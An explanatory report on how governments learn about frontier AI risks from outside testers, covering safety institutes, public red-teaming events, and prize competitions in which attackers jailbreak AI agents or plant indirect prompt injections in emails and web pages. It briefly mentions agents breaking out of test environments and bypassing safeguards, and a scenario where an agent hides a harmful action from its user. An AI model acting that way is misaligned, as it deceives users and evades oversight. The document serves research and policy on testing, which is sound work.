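# How outsiders inform governments about the risks of frontier AI models

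## Why do governments need outsiders to understand frontier AI risks?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. With tools attached, it can also work through a long task on a computer without supervision at each step, and a model working this way is called an AI agent. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

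Governments do not build frontier AI models, so officials have to learn about the dangers from tests or from other people's accounts of tests. AI companies and government staff run some of these tests, but much of the evidence comes from volunteers at public red-teaming events, security bug hunters, university researchers, and small firms and non-profits that specialize in testing models.

Officials ask most often about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Cyberattacks are the most concrete worry at present. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release in 2026, British government testers published an evaluation within a week, warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. For biological and chemical weapons, officials want to know how much a model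 could help someone who has the intention but lacks the knowledge. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, has said that rogue actors are interested in using AI for biological weapons and reconnaissance. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, repeats his warning in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

Loss of control means that an AI agent does something its operators did not intend and cannot reliably notice or stop. Smaller versions have already happened. The same MPs list agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The larger version involves AI that improves itself. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026, after talking to the government's testers and heads of AI companies, that AI development might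 soon involve little or no human work.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. In one common kind, based on a game from computer security, the tester hides a piece of text called a "flag" somewhere in a target system, and the AI agent passes if it finds the flag. Nobody has to judge the answer, so the test is easy to repeat. Britain's government testers use this format extensively, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

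Red-teaming is a less structured method in which a tester tries to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a chemist might spend a day trying to get a model to give the kind of help it should refuse. The British testers also do a more open-ended version, where they start with a goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get.

Red-teamers test a model's safeguards, which include the training that makes it refuse some requests, the filters that block certain questions and answers, and the monitors that flag suspicious users. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them. That wording overstates the danger, because a user who gets past the safeguards gets answers but still has to do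 the laboratory work. Still, the example shows what testers can find and that a company can act on their findings quickly.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance in a test. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise when the tester types the problem into a chat window. Given a command line, a place to keep notes and ten attempts, the same model may pass. A tester who stopped at the chat window would have told the government that the model was harmless. Testers at the British institute wrote in its early years that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user could.

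A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It might record, for example, that outside biologists tried the model before release, give their result in a paragraph, and add what the company changed afterwards. Those biologists would be third-party evaluators, people or organisations that test a model and are neither its developer nor the government. (Usage varies. The British institute's early writing counts government testers as third parties too.)

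### Three government bodies

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops ways of testing them, whatever its official name. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed one. The British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office matter most for getting outside evidence to governments, and they differ in what entitles them to access a model.

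Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department at the time, called this a reset. Both names are abbreviated as UK AISI. The institute's website says it has more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

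UK AISI has access to unreleased models only because companies agree to share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Britain had no law to invoke in response. Access resumed after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request. The Telegraph first reported this reversal, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays its report. The MPs' report of November 2026 lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents,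 or act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own.

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name, CAISI.

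American access is voluntary too. The page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. A classified test of models' cyber capabilities runs alongside this work under Executive Order 14409. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and the page's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, which the British government has put at the top of its agenda. The centre is also small, with funding for 2026 of about US$10 million according to The Star, roughly an eighth of what UK AISI receives in a year.

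The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the EU AI Office within the Commission, the EU's executive, and took effect on 21 February 2024. The office is the only one of the three with a legal right to access models. Under the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the Commission can use these powers from 2 August 2026 and fine a provider that refuses up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends this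 access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and to everything the provider's own employees can reach.

The EU has a legal right of access but seems to have too few testers to use it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its coming enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain has the testers but lacks this legal power.

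### What outsiders supply, and what they lack

Even the best-staffed government institute has too few people to test everything. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, but expert red-teaming is slow. The institute says red-teaming often covers a narrower set of areas than automated tests do, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. One attempt by one expert is weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of people with plenty of time try the same thing. Having many outsiders attack a model comes closer to those conditions, and The Star reports that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in models whose developers have their own safety teams.

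Governments also lack specialist skills, and hiring more generalists would not fix that. Someone who can judge whether a model gives sound advice on handling a pathogen is unlikely to be able to tell whether an agent is hiding its intentions. Some outside organisations specialise in particular risks. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models could replicate on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, studies deception and scheming. Even within cybersecurity, the British testers found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Governments also seek outsiders' advice on methods. NIST is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from a model.

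The argument that outsiders are faster is more mixed. UK AISI's early testing plan allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round, including the report, and several weeks for a full round with expert red-teaming and studies of human users. A company about to release a model may not wait that long. The work also continues after release, because a new tool or better agent software can make an existing model more capable, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Outsiders who use a model every day can notice such changes after the official team has moved on to the next one. But a government team with early access and tests ready to run can be as quick as anyone. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

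Officials also need assessments that are independent of the companies, since a developer has an interest in the results of its own tests. They may need independence from other governments too. The White House's request of September 2026 concerned sharing with UK AISI, and without outsiders, a country with no institute of its own would have to choose between the companies' claims and American assessments, some of them classified. Brundage and colleagues argue on similar grounds for a profession of private auditors, so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise and agility. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so there is reason to read their case for more outside assessment with some care. But they acknowledge how far present practice falls short of independence. When developers give outsiders non-public access, they usually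 do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Outsiders lack information about who might cause harm and how. A test measures what a model can do, but a capability is a risk only if it helps someone with particular skills and materials get past an obstacle that used to stop them. Suppose an outside biologist finds that a model correctly answers a hard question about a pathogen. The importance of that finding depends on whether any group is trying to do what the answer would help with, and on what that group has been unable to work out for itself. The biologist almost certainly doesn't know this, though intelligence agencies may. The AI Security Institute writes that detailed modelling of risks often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take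 them. CAISI's tasks accordingly include developing tests with the US intelligence agencies.

The two kinds of knowledge are hard to combine. An outsider who cannot see the government's threat assessment may spend months on a weakness that worries no one in government, and mention only in passing the one that worries officials. An official who recognises the more worrying weakness may not be free to say so.

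### How a finding reaches an official

An outside result can reach a safety institute or regulator by several routes, and the route affects how much of it arrives.

| Route | How the finding travels | What the official receives |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned work | A government hires or appoints a tester, who reports to it | The full result, often in confidence |
| Event that officials help design or judge | Participants attack models under rules that officials helped to set | Whatever record the organisers keep and share |
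| Company's system card | A developer lets outsiders test a model and summarises their results at release | The developer's summary |
| Direct report | A researcher takes a finding straight to an institute or regulator | The researcher's own evidence, sometimes before publication |
| Published paper | A researcher publishes, and officials read the paper | The same text that everyone else can read, attackers included |
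| Legally required audit | A law obliges a developer to admit an independent auditor | As much of the auditor's report as the law provides for |

The routes can overlap, as when an evaluator tests a model under contract with its developer, has a summary published in the system card, and later publishes a fuller paper. They also differ in who can hold back a finding. A developer has the most control over its own system card and the least over a paper by a researcher who used the public version of the model, but that researcher has seen only what any customer sees. Brundage and colleagues judge that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, so the evidence that companies find hardest to filter is usually also the shallowest.

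Direct reports need someone to receive them. The EU AI Office has had that duty since its founding, when the European Commission made collecting complaints and alerts one of its tasks. Audits would in principle give officials the most information. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Britain has no frontier AI law that would require an audit, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among the ten gaps it identifies.

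## What did the first public red-teaming events give governments?

The first large public red-teaming event was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

### DEF CON 2023

The White House announced the challenge in May 2023, after President Biden and Vice President Harris met leading AI companies, and helped design it. Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote that August that his office had given the organisers technical help. The tasks followed the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the companies agreed to take part only after the White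 House got involved. The companies also set conditions. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like", and the organisers expected that they would not be free to compare the companies' models.

Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, so some accounts count nine. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, without knowing which company's model they were using. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, a message count that the headline rounds up.

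One of the easier tasks was to make a model describe a place that does not exist. Others were to extract a stored credit card number or get a model to assert that some groups of people are worth less than others. Participants submitted conversations in which they thought a model had failed, and judges awarded points. The judges sometimes disagreed. When one model said doctors had more value than people in other professions, some judges considered this a failure, while others considered it a reasonable remark about the usefulness of medicine.

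The organisers planned to publish first findings with NIST and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, in October 2023, and a fuller report in February 2024. The fuller report was out by that spring, when OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduced its summary. According to ITPro Today, out of 2,702 submissions, judges accepted 76 percent of those on faulty mathematics, 61 percent of those on invented geography and 45 percent of those on false legal information. Participants found it much harder to make the models break their own rules.

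Those percentages are shares of submitted conversations, and participants submitted only the ones they thought had worked. There were more than six conversations for every submission, so the success rate per attempt would probably be a good deal lower.

The report also found that the most successful attempts looked much like ordinary use. People who volunteer their opinions and personal details may unintentionally push a model into agreeing with them. This is useful to officials because it suggests that some failures will reach users who aren't trying to cause them. But the data did not label the models by company, and the models were hardly comparable anyway, since some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection. Officials could therefore learn something about chatbots in general, but they could not tell which companies' safeguards worked.

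It is unclear how much of the raw data officials saw. Crouse (2023) wrote in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Mislove described more limited sharing, in which the companies would get the data to improve their models, a full report would follow, and approved researchers might get access later. The press release promised the caucus "educational programming". The organisers did send the 2024 report to their government partners and the companies for review before publication. Two of the companies, Cohere and Google, had staff among its authors.

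### DEF CON 2024

In 2023, as AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains, participants looked for single examples of a model behaving badly. In August 2024, the organisers instead required them to write a report showing that one model failed systematically. The model was OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a second model, WildGuard, was used to filter out harmful requests. OLMo was less capable than the leading models of the time, so the event provides more evidence about how to report flaws than about risks at the frontier.

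Language models answer partly at random, so one bad answer proves little. Participants therefore tried to disprove claims in the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and performance. The organisers had deliberately filled it with claims that no model could meet, such as that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To disprove such a claim, a participant needed enough prompts and answers to show that the real rate was worse.

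*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. The judges, who came from the Allen Institute and the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, asked whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a participant had shown another instance of a known weakness.

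The judges also had to change the rules during the event. On the first day they introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks, which are attacks that get round a model's refusals, and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. This frustrated one security engineer, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to build broader demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total.

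Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. In his account for CSET, he recalls submitting eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information and being told that he needed 20. His final report showed that OLMo would give legal advice, some of it wrong, and would summarise legislation that did not exist. Within days, the developer responded by adding a warning about professional advice to the model card, which is the developer's document and not a government's.

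McGregor and colleagues report that the event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could report the model's failures and leave out its successes. Spot checks caught several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The judges also found that the organisers had mistakenly made jailbreaks easier by connecting WildGuard to OLMo in a way that asked the model to refuse harmful requests instead of blocking the answers outright. Some of the reported flaws therefore came from the event's set-up, and an official who read only the list of findings could not have told which.

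CSET's observers welcomed the added rigour. But they noticed that "AI red-teaming" had come to mean typing prompts into a language model, which leaves out attacks on the software around it. CSET (2024) also lists as an open question whether policymakers who require red-teaming want the same thing from it as developers do. Shea-Blymyer worried that it is not obvious whether a developer should have to disclose uneven results, for example if a model refuses 95 percent of toxic questions in general but only 90 percent of those about left-handed people.

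Governments had a small part in this. UK AISI supplied Inspect, its free software for writing evaluations, and some example code, but most participants preferred a simpler web page. No government official sat on the judging panel.

### NIST's exercise and the report it did not publish

In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence recruited members of the public to attack AI systems in two rounds for NIST's pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

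Any adult living in the United States could join the first, which ran online in September and October. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three harmless scenarios, trying to make a television guide reveal plots, a meal planner give harmful advice and a travel assistant state falsehoods. In NIST's instructions to red-teamers, the plot spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information. Such stand-ins let an agency open a test to everyone without asking anyone to seek out something dangerous. But results from them are weak evidence about real dangers, since developers presumably work much harder to block weapons advice than plot spoilers.

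In November 2025, NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on the ARIA pilot. It describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, using fixed prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users. Even in these tests, judging was difficult. Annotators made 185 judgements that an application had broken its rules and 445 that it had not, and in another 111 they could not tell (NIST, 2025). After calibration, NIST counted 49 violations and 218 non-violations. The share of violations among clear answers was 29 percent before calibration and 18 percent after.

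The second round took place in person from 24 to 26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers picked the team from the 30 highest scorers online. Over two days, about 40 researchers attacked four systems: Meta's language model Llama; Anote, a platform for building AI models; an avatar generator from Synthesia; and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Company representatives were in the room. WIRED revealed in 2025 that the government's report on the results had not been published, in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's reporting.

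The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in certain languages other than English, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The count does not measure how serious the average weakness was. The participants had organised their attacks by AI 600-1, NIST's catalogue of the risks of generative AI. Their most directly useful finding for NIST may have been that some of its categories were too vague to use.

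NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the new government's hostility to diversity programmes played a part. Some of these sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The change of government is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST also published the ARIA pilot report under Trump, though that report covered less sensitive topics, recipes and plot spoilers.

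The organisers seem to have become cautious too. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (August 2024) named NIST as Humane Intelligence's partner in the competition. When Kennedy and colleagues described the Arlington round a year later, they credited an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

NIST staff presumably know what the participants found. One participant recalls in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that they talked at the event with people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office. But foreign safety institutes and developers whose models had similar weaknesses had no published report to learn from.

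The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, told federal agencies to coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative" in which American academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. A few months before WIRED's story, few people would have expected the Trump administration to ask for more such events. No public report of such a hackathon seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An agency could have held one quietly, though that would be an odd way to draw on the country's universities.

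### Singapore's challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, ran its own exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. It wanted to know whether language models repeat the stereotypes of Asian societies, which most Western tests of bias do not cover. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person in Singapore. They came from nine countries (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam). Another 308 people took part online in December. The four models tested included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

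The experts decided in advance what would count as a failure. In workshops before the event, each country's group named the three kinds of bias that mattered most there, and India's group added caste. During the event, the experts wrote prompts as an ordinary user would, in English and in a regional language, and trained annotators checked their submissions. The annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions from the in-person round and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online round, about 60 percent in each.

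IMDA reports that regional languages accounted for 69 percent of the successes in person and English for 31 percent. It takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' own language skills affected the result. These figures are shares of successes, not success rates, so the regional share could also be higher because people tried harder in their own languages. Similarly, 86 percent of the successes needed only one prompt, but the scoring system rewarded single prompts because IMDA wanted material it could turn into automated tests. IMDA calls the findings indicative. The Arlington results and one Massachusetts Institute of Technology student's comparison of English and German at DEF CON in 2023 also suggest that safeguards are weaker outside English, which makes that conclusion more believable than any one of these exercises could.

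The report came out in February 2025, two months after the online round ended. In 2026, IMDA ran another challenge, which tested whether AI applications leak data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, with observers from the international network of safety institutes. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the challenge again found weaker protection in regional languages.

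### Did the events inform policy?

Kennedy and colleagues argue that public red-teaming gives governments a diverse pool of testers who know how people in a country speak and what offends them. They also argue that it helps small companies that could not pay for such tests. Several members of the group work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, which ran the events, so their claims need checking against what officials did with the results.

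Singapore has the best claim to a documented use. IMDA chose the question, ran the test, published the results and said it would use them to build benchmarks for cultural bias. Kennedy and colleagues say that the government is pursuing this work. IMDA also reported that India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise. These uses are all in testing, and none is a rule that companies must follow.

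The American evidence is weaker. Mislove said in August 2023 that the DEF CON event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to find new risks, while noting that the organisers were still analysing the results. President Biden's executive order on AI followed that October, and it mentions red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). But the event's findings came out in 2024, so they are unlikely to have shaped the order. The White House had also obtained promises of outside security testing from AI companies before the event, which may only have made officials more confident in a policy that they had already chosen.

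NIST could have used the participants' complaint about vague risk categories to improve its framework. The Action Plan did call for revising the framework, but to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change".

Much of the rest was publicity and training. The director of the White House science office toured the 2023 event and tried some of the tasks. SeedAI and its partners brought 220 community college students, and the organisers of the 2024 event said they wanted to teach participants how professionals test and report on models. Such training has some value for governments that are short of testers, and the Arlington team shows that an open competition can find capable people an agency would not otherwise have met.

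The topics tested also limited what officials could learn. The events were not designed to measure two of the risks that worry governments most (biological weapons and loss of control), and cybersecurity was one of many topics. Prize competitions run with UK AISI and CAISI have since focused more on security, and NIST expects their results to improve its future evaluations.

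## What can a prize competition with thousands of attackers measure?

At DEF CON in 2023, each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop. In a prize competition, people can attack AI models from home for weeks and earn money when they succeed, which is closer to what a patient criminal might do. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University started Gray Swan, a security company that has run several of these competitions. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in its first, held in September and October 2024. They made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. In spring 2025, UK AISI was the main sponsor of a competition with about eighteen times as many attempts.

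### How the organisers built it

The UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants registered on a website and talked to AI agents that had simulated tools, so an agent could delete a calendar or sell medicine without real-world effects. Each agent ran on one of 22 models, some still unreleased, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Gray Swan hid the models' identities behind the names of stars and constellations. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, anyone who tried to identify a model risked disqualification. Anonymity makes it harder for participants to gang up on a company they dislike or rely on what they already know about a model.

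The organisers defined failure in advance by writing 44 target behaviours, each with an agent, the rules it should follow and a harmful outcome for participants to bring about. For example, a medical clerk agent had to keep other patients' records private, and a pharmaceutical sales agent had to respect a legal price limit on insulin. In some tasks the participant talked to the agent directly. Others involved indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker other than the user plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Gray Swan released the behaviours in four waves, about a week apart, so that latecomers could still win and the leaders had new targets.

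Automatic judges assessed attempts first, because 1.8 million were too many to judge by hand. For some behaviours, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. For others, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and then ask for a human decision. UK AISI's staff made those decisions and helped to calibrate the automatic judges. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, also became a judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April, four days before the competition ended. Gray Swan credits UK AISI with all the manual reviews, so the US institute probably did little of the judging.

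UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded the $171,800 in prizes. Half of the money went to the people who broke the most behaviours. Another $45,000 was split among all successful attacks, and $25,800 rewarded the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a wave. Newcomers could win a total of $5,000. The remaining $10,000 was for examples of models refusing harmless requests. These examples are useful because a model could resist every attack by refusing every request.

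Each participant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so nobody could mass-produce jailbreaks for money, as participants had at DEF CON in 2024. Gray Swan also banned automated tools. 161 people won money, and the top ten got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. The top five each had 924 distinct successes, so the organisers ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, these five had probably broken everything available to them.

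### What happened in the two competitions

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks, of which some 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour, but some failed more often than others. In the results that Gray Swan (2025) published that May, attacks succeeded in 1.47 percent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode and in 6.49 percent of those with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The best model from a company other than Anthropic was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 2.41 percent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 did slightly worse, at 2.58 percent, and Zou and colleagues found little connection in general between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Seven of the models remain anonymous at their developers' request, although their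 scores are public.

Gray Swan held a second competition in the last quarter of 2025. It lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack now succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts email marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

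The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, gives rounded figures of more than 250,000 attempts by more than 400 people. Every model again failed at least once. Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much wider spread than in the spring. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists it among the users of Gray Swan's security platform.

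### What counts as one attack?

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. For the spring competition, that is 62,000 divided by 1.8 million, or about 3.4 percent. Zou and colleagues also give an average of 12.7 percent, made up of 5.7 percent for direct attacks and 27.1 percent for indirect ones. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported this average as the share of attacks that succeeded. But the highest of the 22 models' published rates is 6.49 percent, so no average of those rates could be 12.7 percent, and the 3.4 and 12.7 percent figures must count different things.

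The lower figure is a share of chats, meaning all the conversations that participants had with an agent. The paper does not state what the higher figure, 12.7 percent, measures, but it is probably a share of submissions. In the second competition, participants could try an attack, see what the agent did, and submit only the promising attempts for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 chats, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2 percent of chats and 12.8 percent of submissions, almost the same two rates as in the spring. The 12.7 percent could also be an average across behaviours, which would give an easy task that took a few tries as much weight as a hard one that took thousands. In either case, it is not the chance that a single attempt will work. In a later talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gave the rate as one violation in 25 chats, or 4 percent.

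The same competition can produce almost any headline, depending on what one counts. These figures all come from the second:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes per chat, all models | 3.2% |
| Successes per submission, all models | 12.8% |
| Successes per chat, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once | 35% |
| Models that failed at least once | 100% |

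An official will often also want to know how likely an attacker is to get through eventually. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 3.4 percent and 100 tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 3 percent, so the attacker has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

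The 97 percent could be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that attempts succeed 34 percent of the time against one agent in ten and never against the other nine. The average is still 3.4 percent, but someone who picks an agent at random and tries 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of success, because that is the chance of picking the vulnerable agent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a milder version of this in experiments on two older Llama models. Under most settings, a single try worked about 20 percent of the time on average. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied a good deal between settings, because it depended on how the successes were spread over the questions.

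The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same thing. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants did not spread their efforts evenly, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others for that model.

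Most of the attempts also came from a small number of people, who tend to reuse their own ideas, and many variations on a bad idea are far less useful than the same number of different ideas. In the second competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity.

But 97 percent may be too low for a determined attacker facing an easy target. Attackers can learn about the agent from failed attempts, so the hundredth try may be better than the first. The prize rules probably also lowered the average success rate. A second success on the same behaviour and model earned no more points, so participants had an incentive to leave an easy target after a few tries and spend hundreds on a hard one.

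### Comparing models

The competitions are most useful for comparing models, because many people attacked each model under the same rules. In the second competition, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the models that more people attacked did not do noticeably worse. About 60 of 12,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 1,700 of 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

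Smaller differences between models are less reliable. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring competition late, after participants had practised for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. In the second competition, three models could not process images and so skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst rate, 16.2 percent, in those scenarios. When the organisers later ran a fixed set of successful attacks against every model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The attacks succeeded against it 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51 percent for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

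Judging errors can also make equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and an automatic judge is right 80 percent of the time about each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates can be 60 and 46 percent. Zou and colleagues found false alarms when they read some of the accepted attacks. In one, the automatic judges had accepted a single word repeated over and over as forbidden French text. The organisers of the second competition relied more on programs that check what the agent did. These are harder to fool, and 39 of the 41 scenarios used one.

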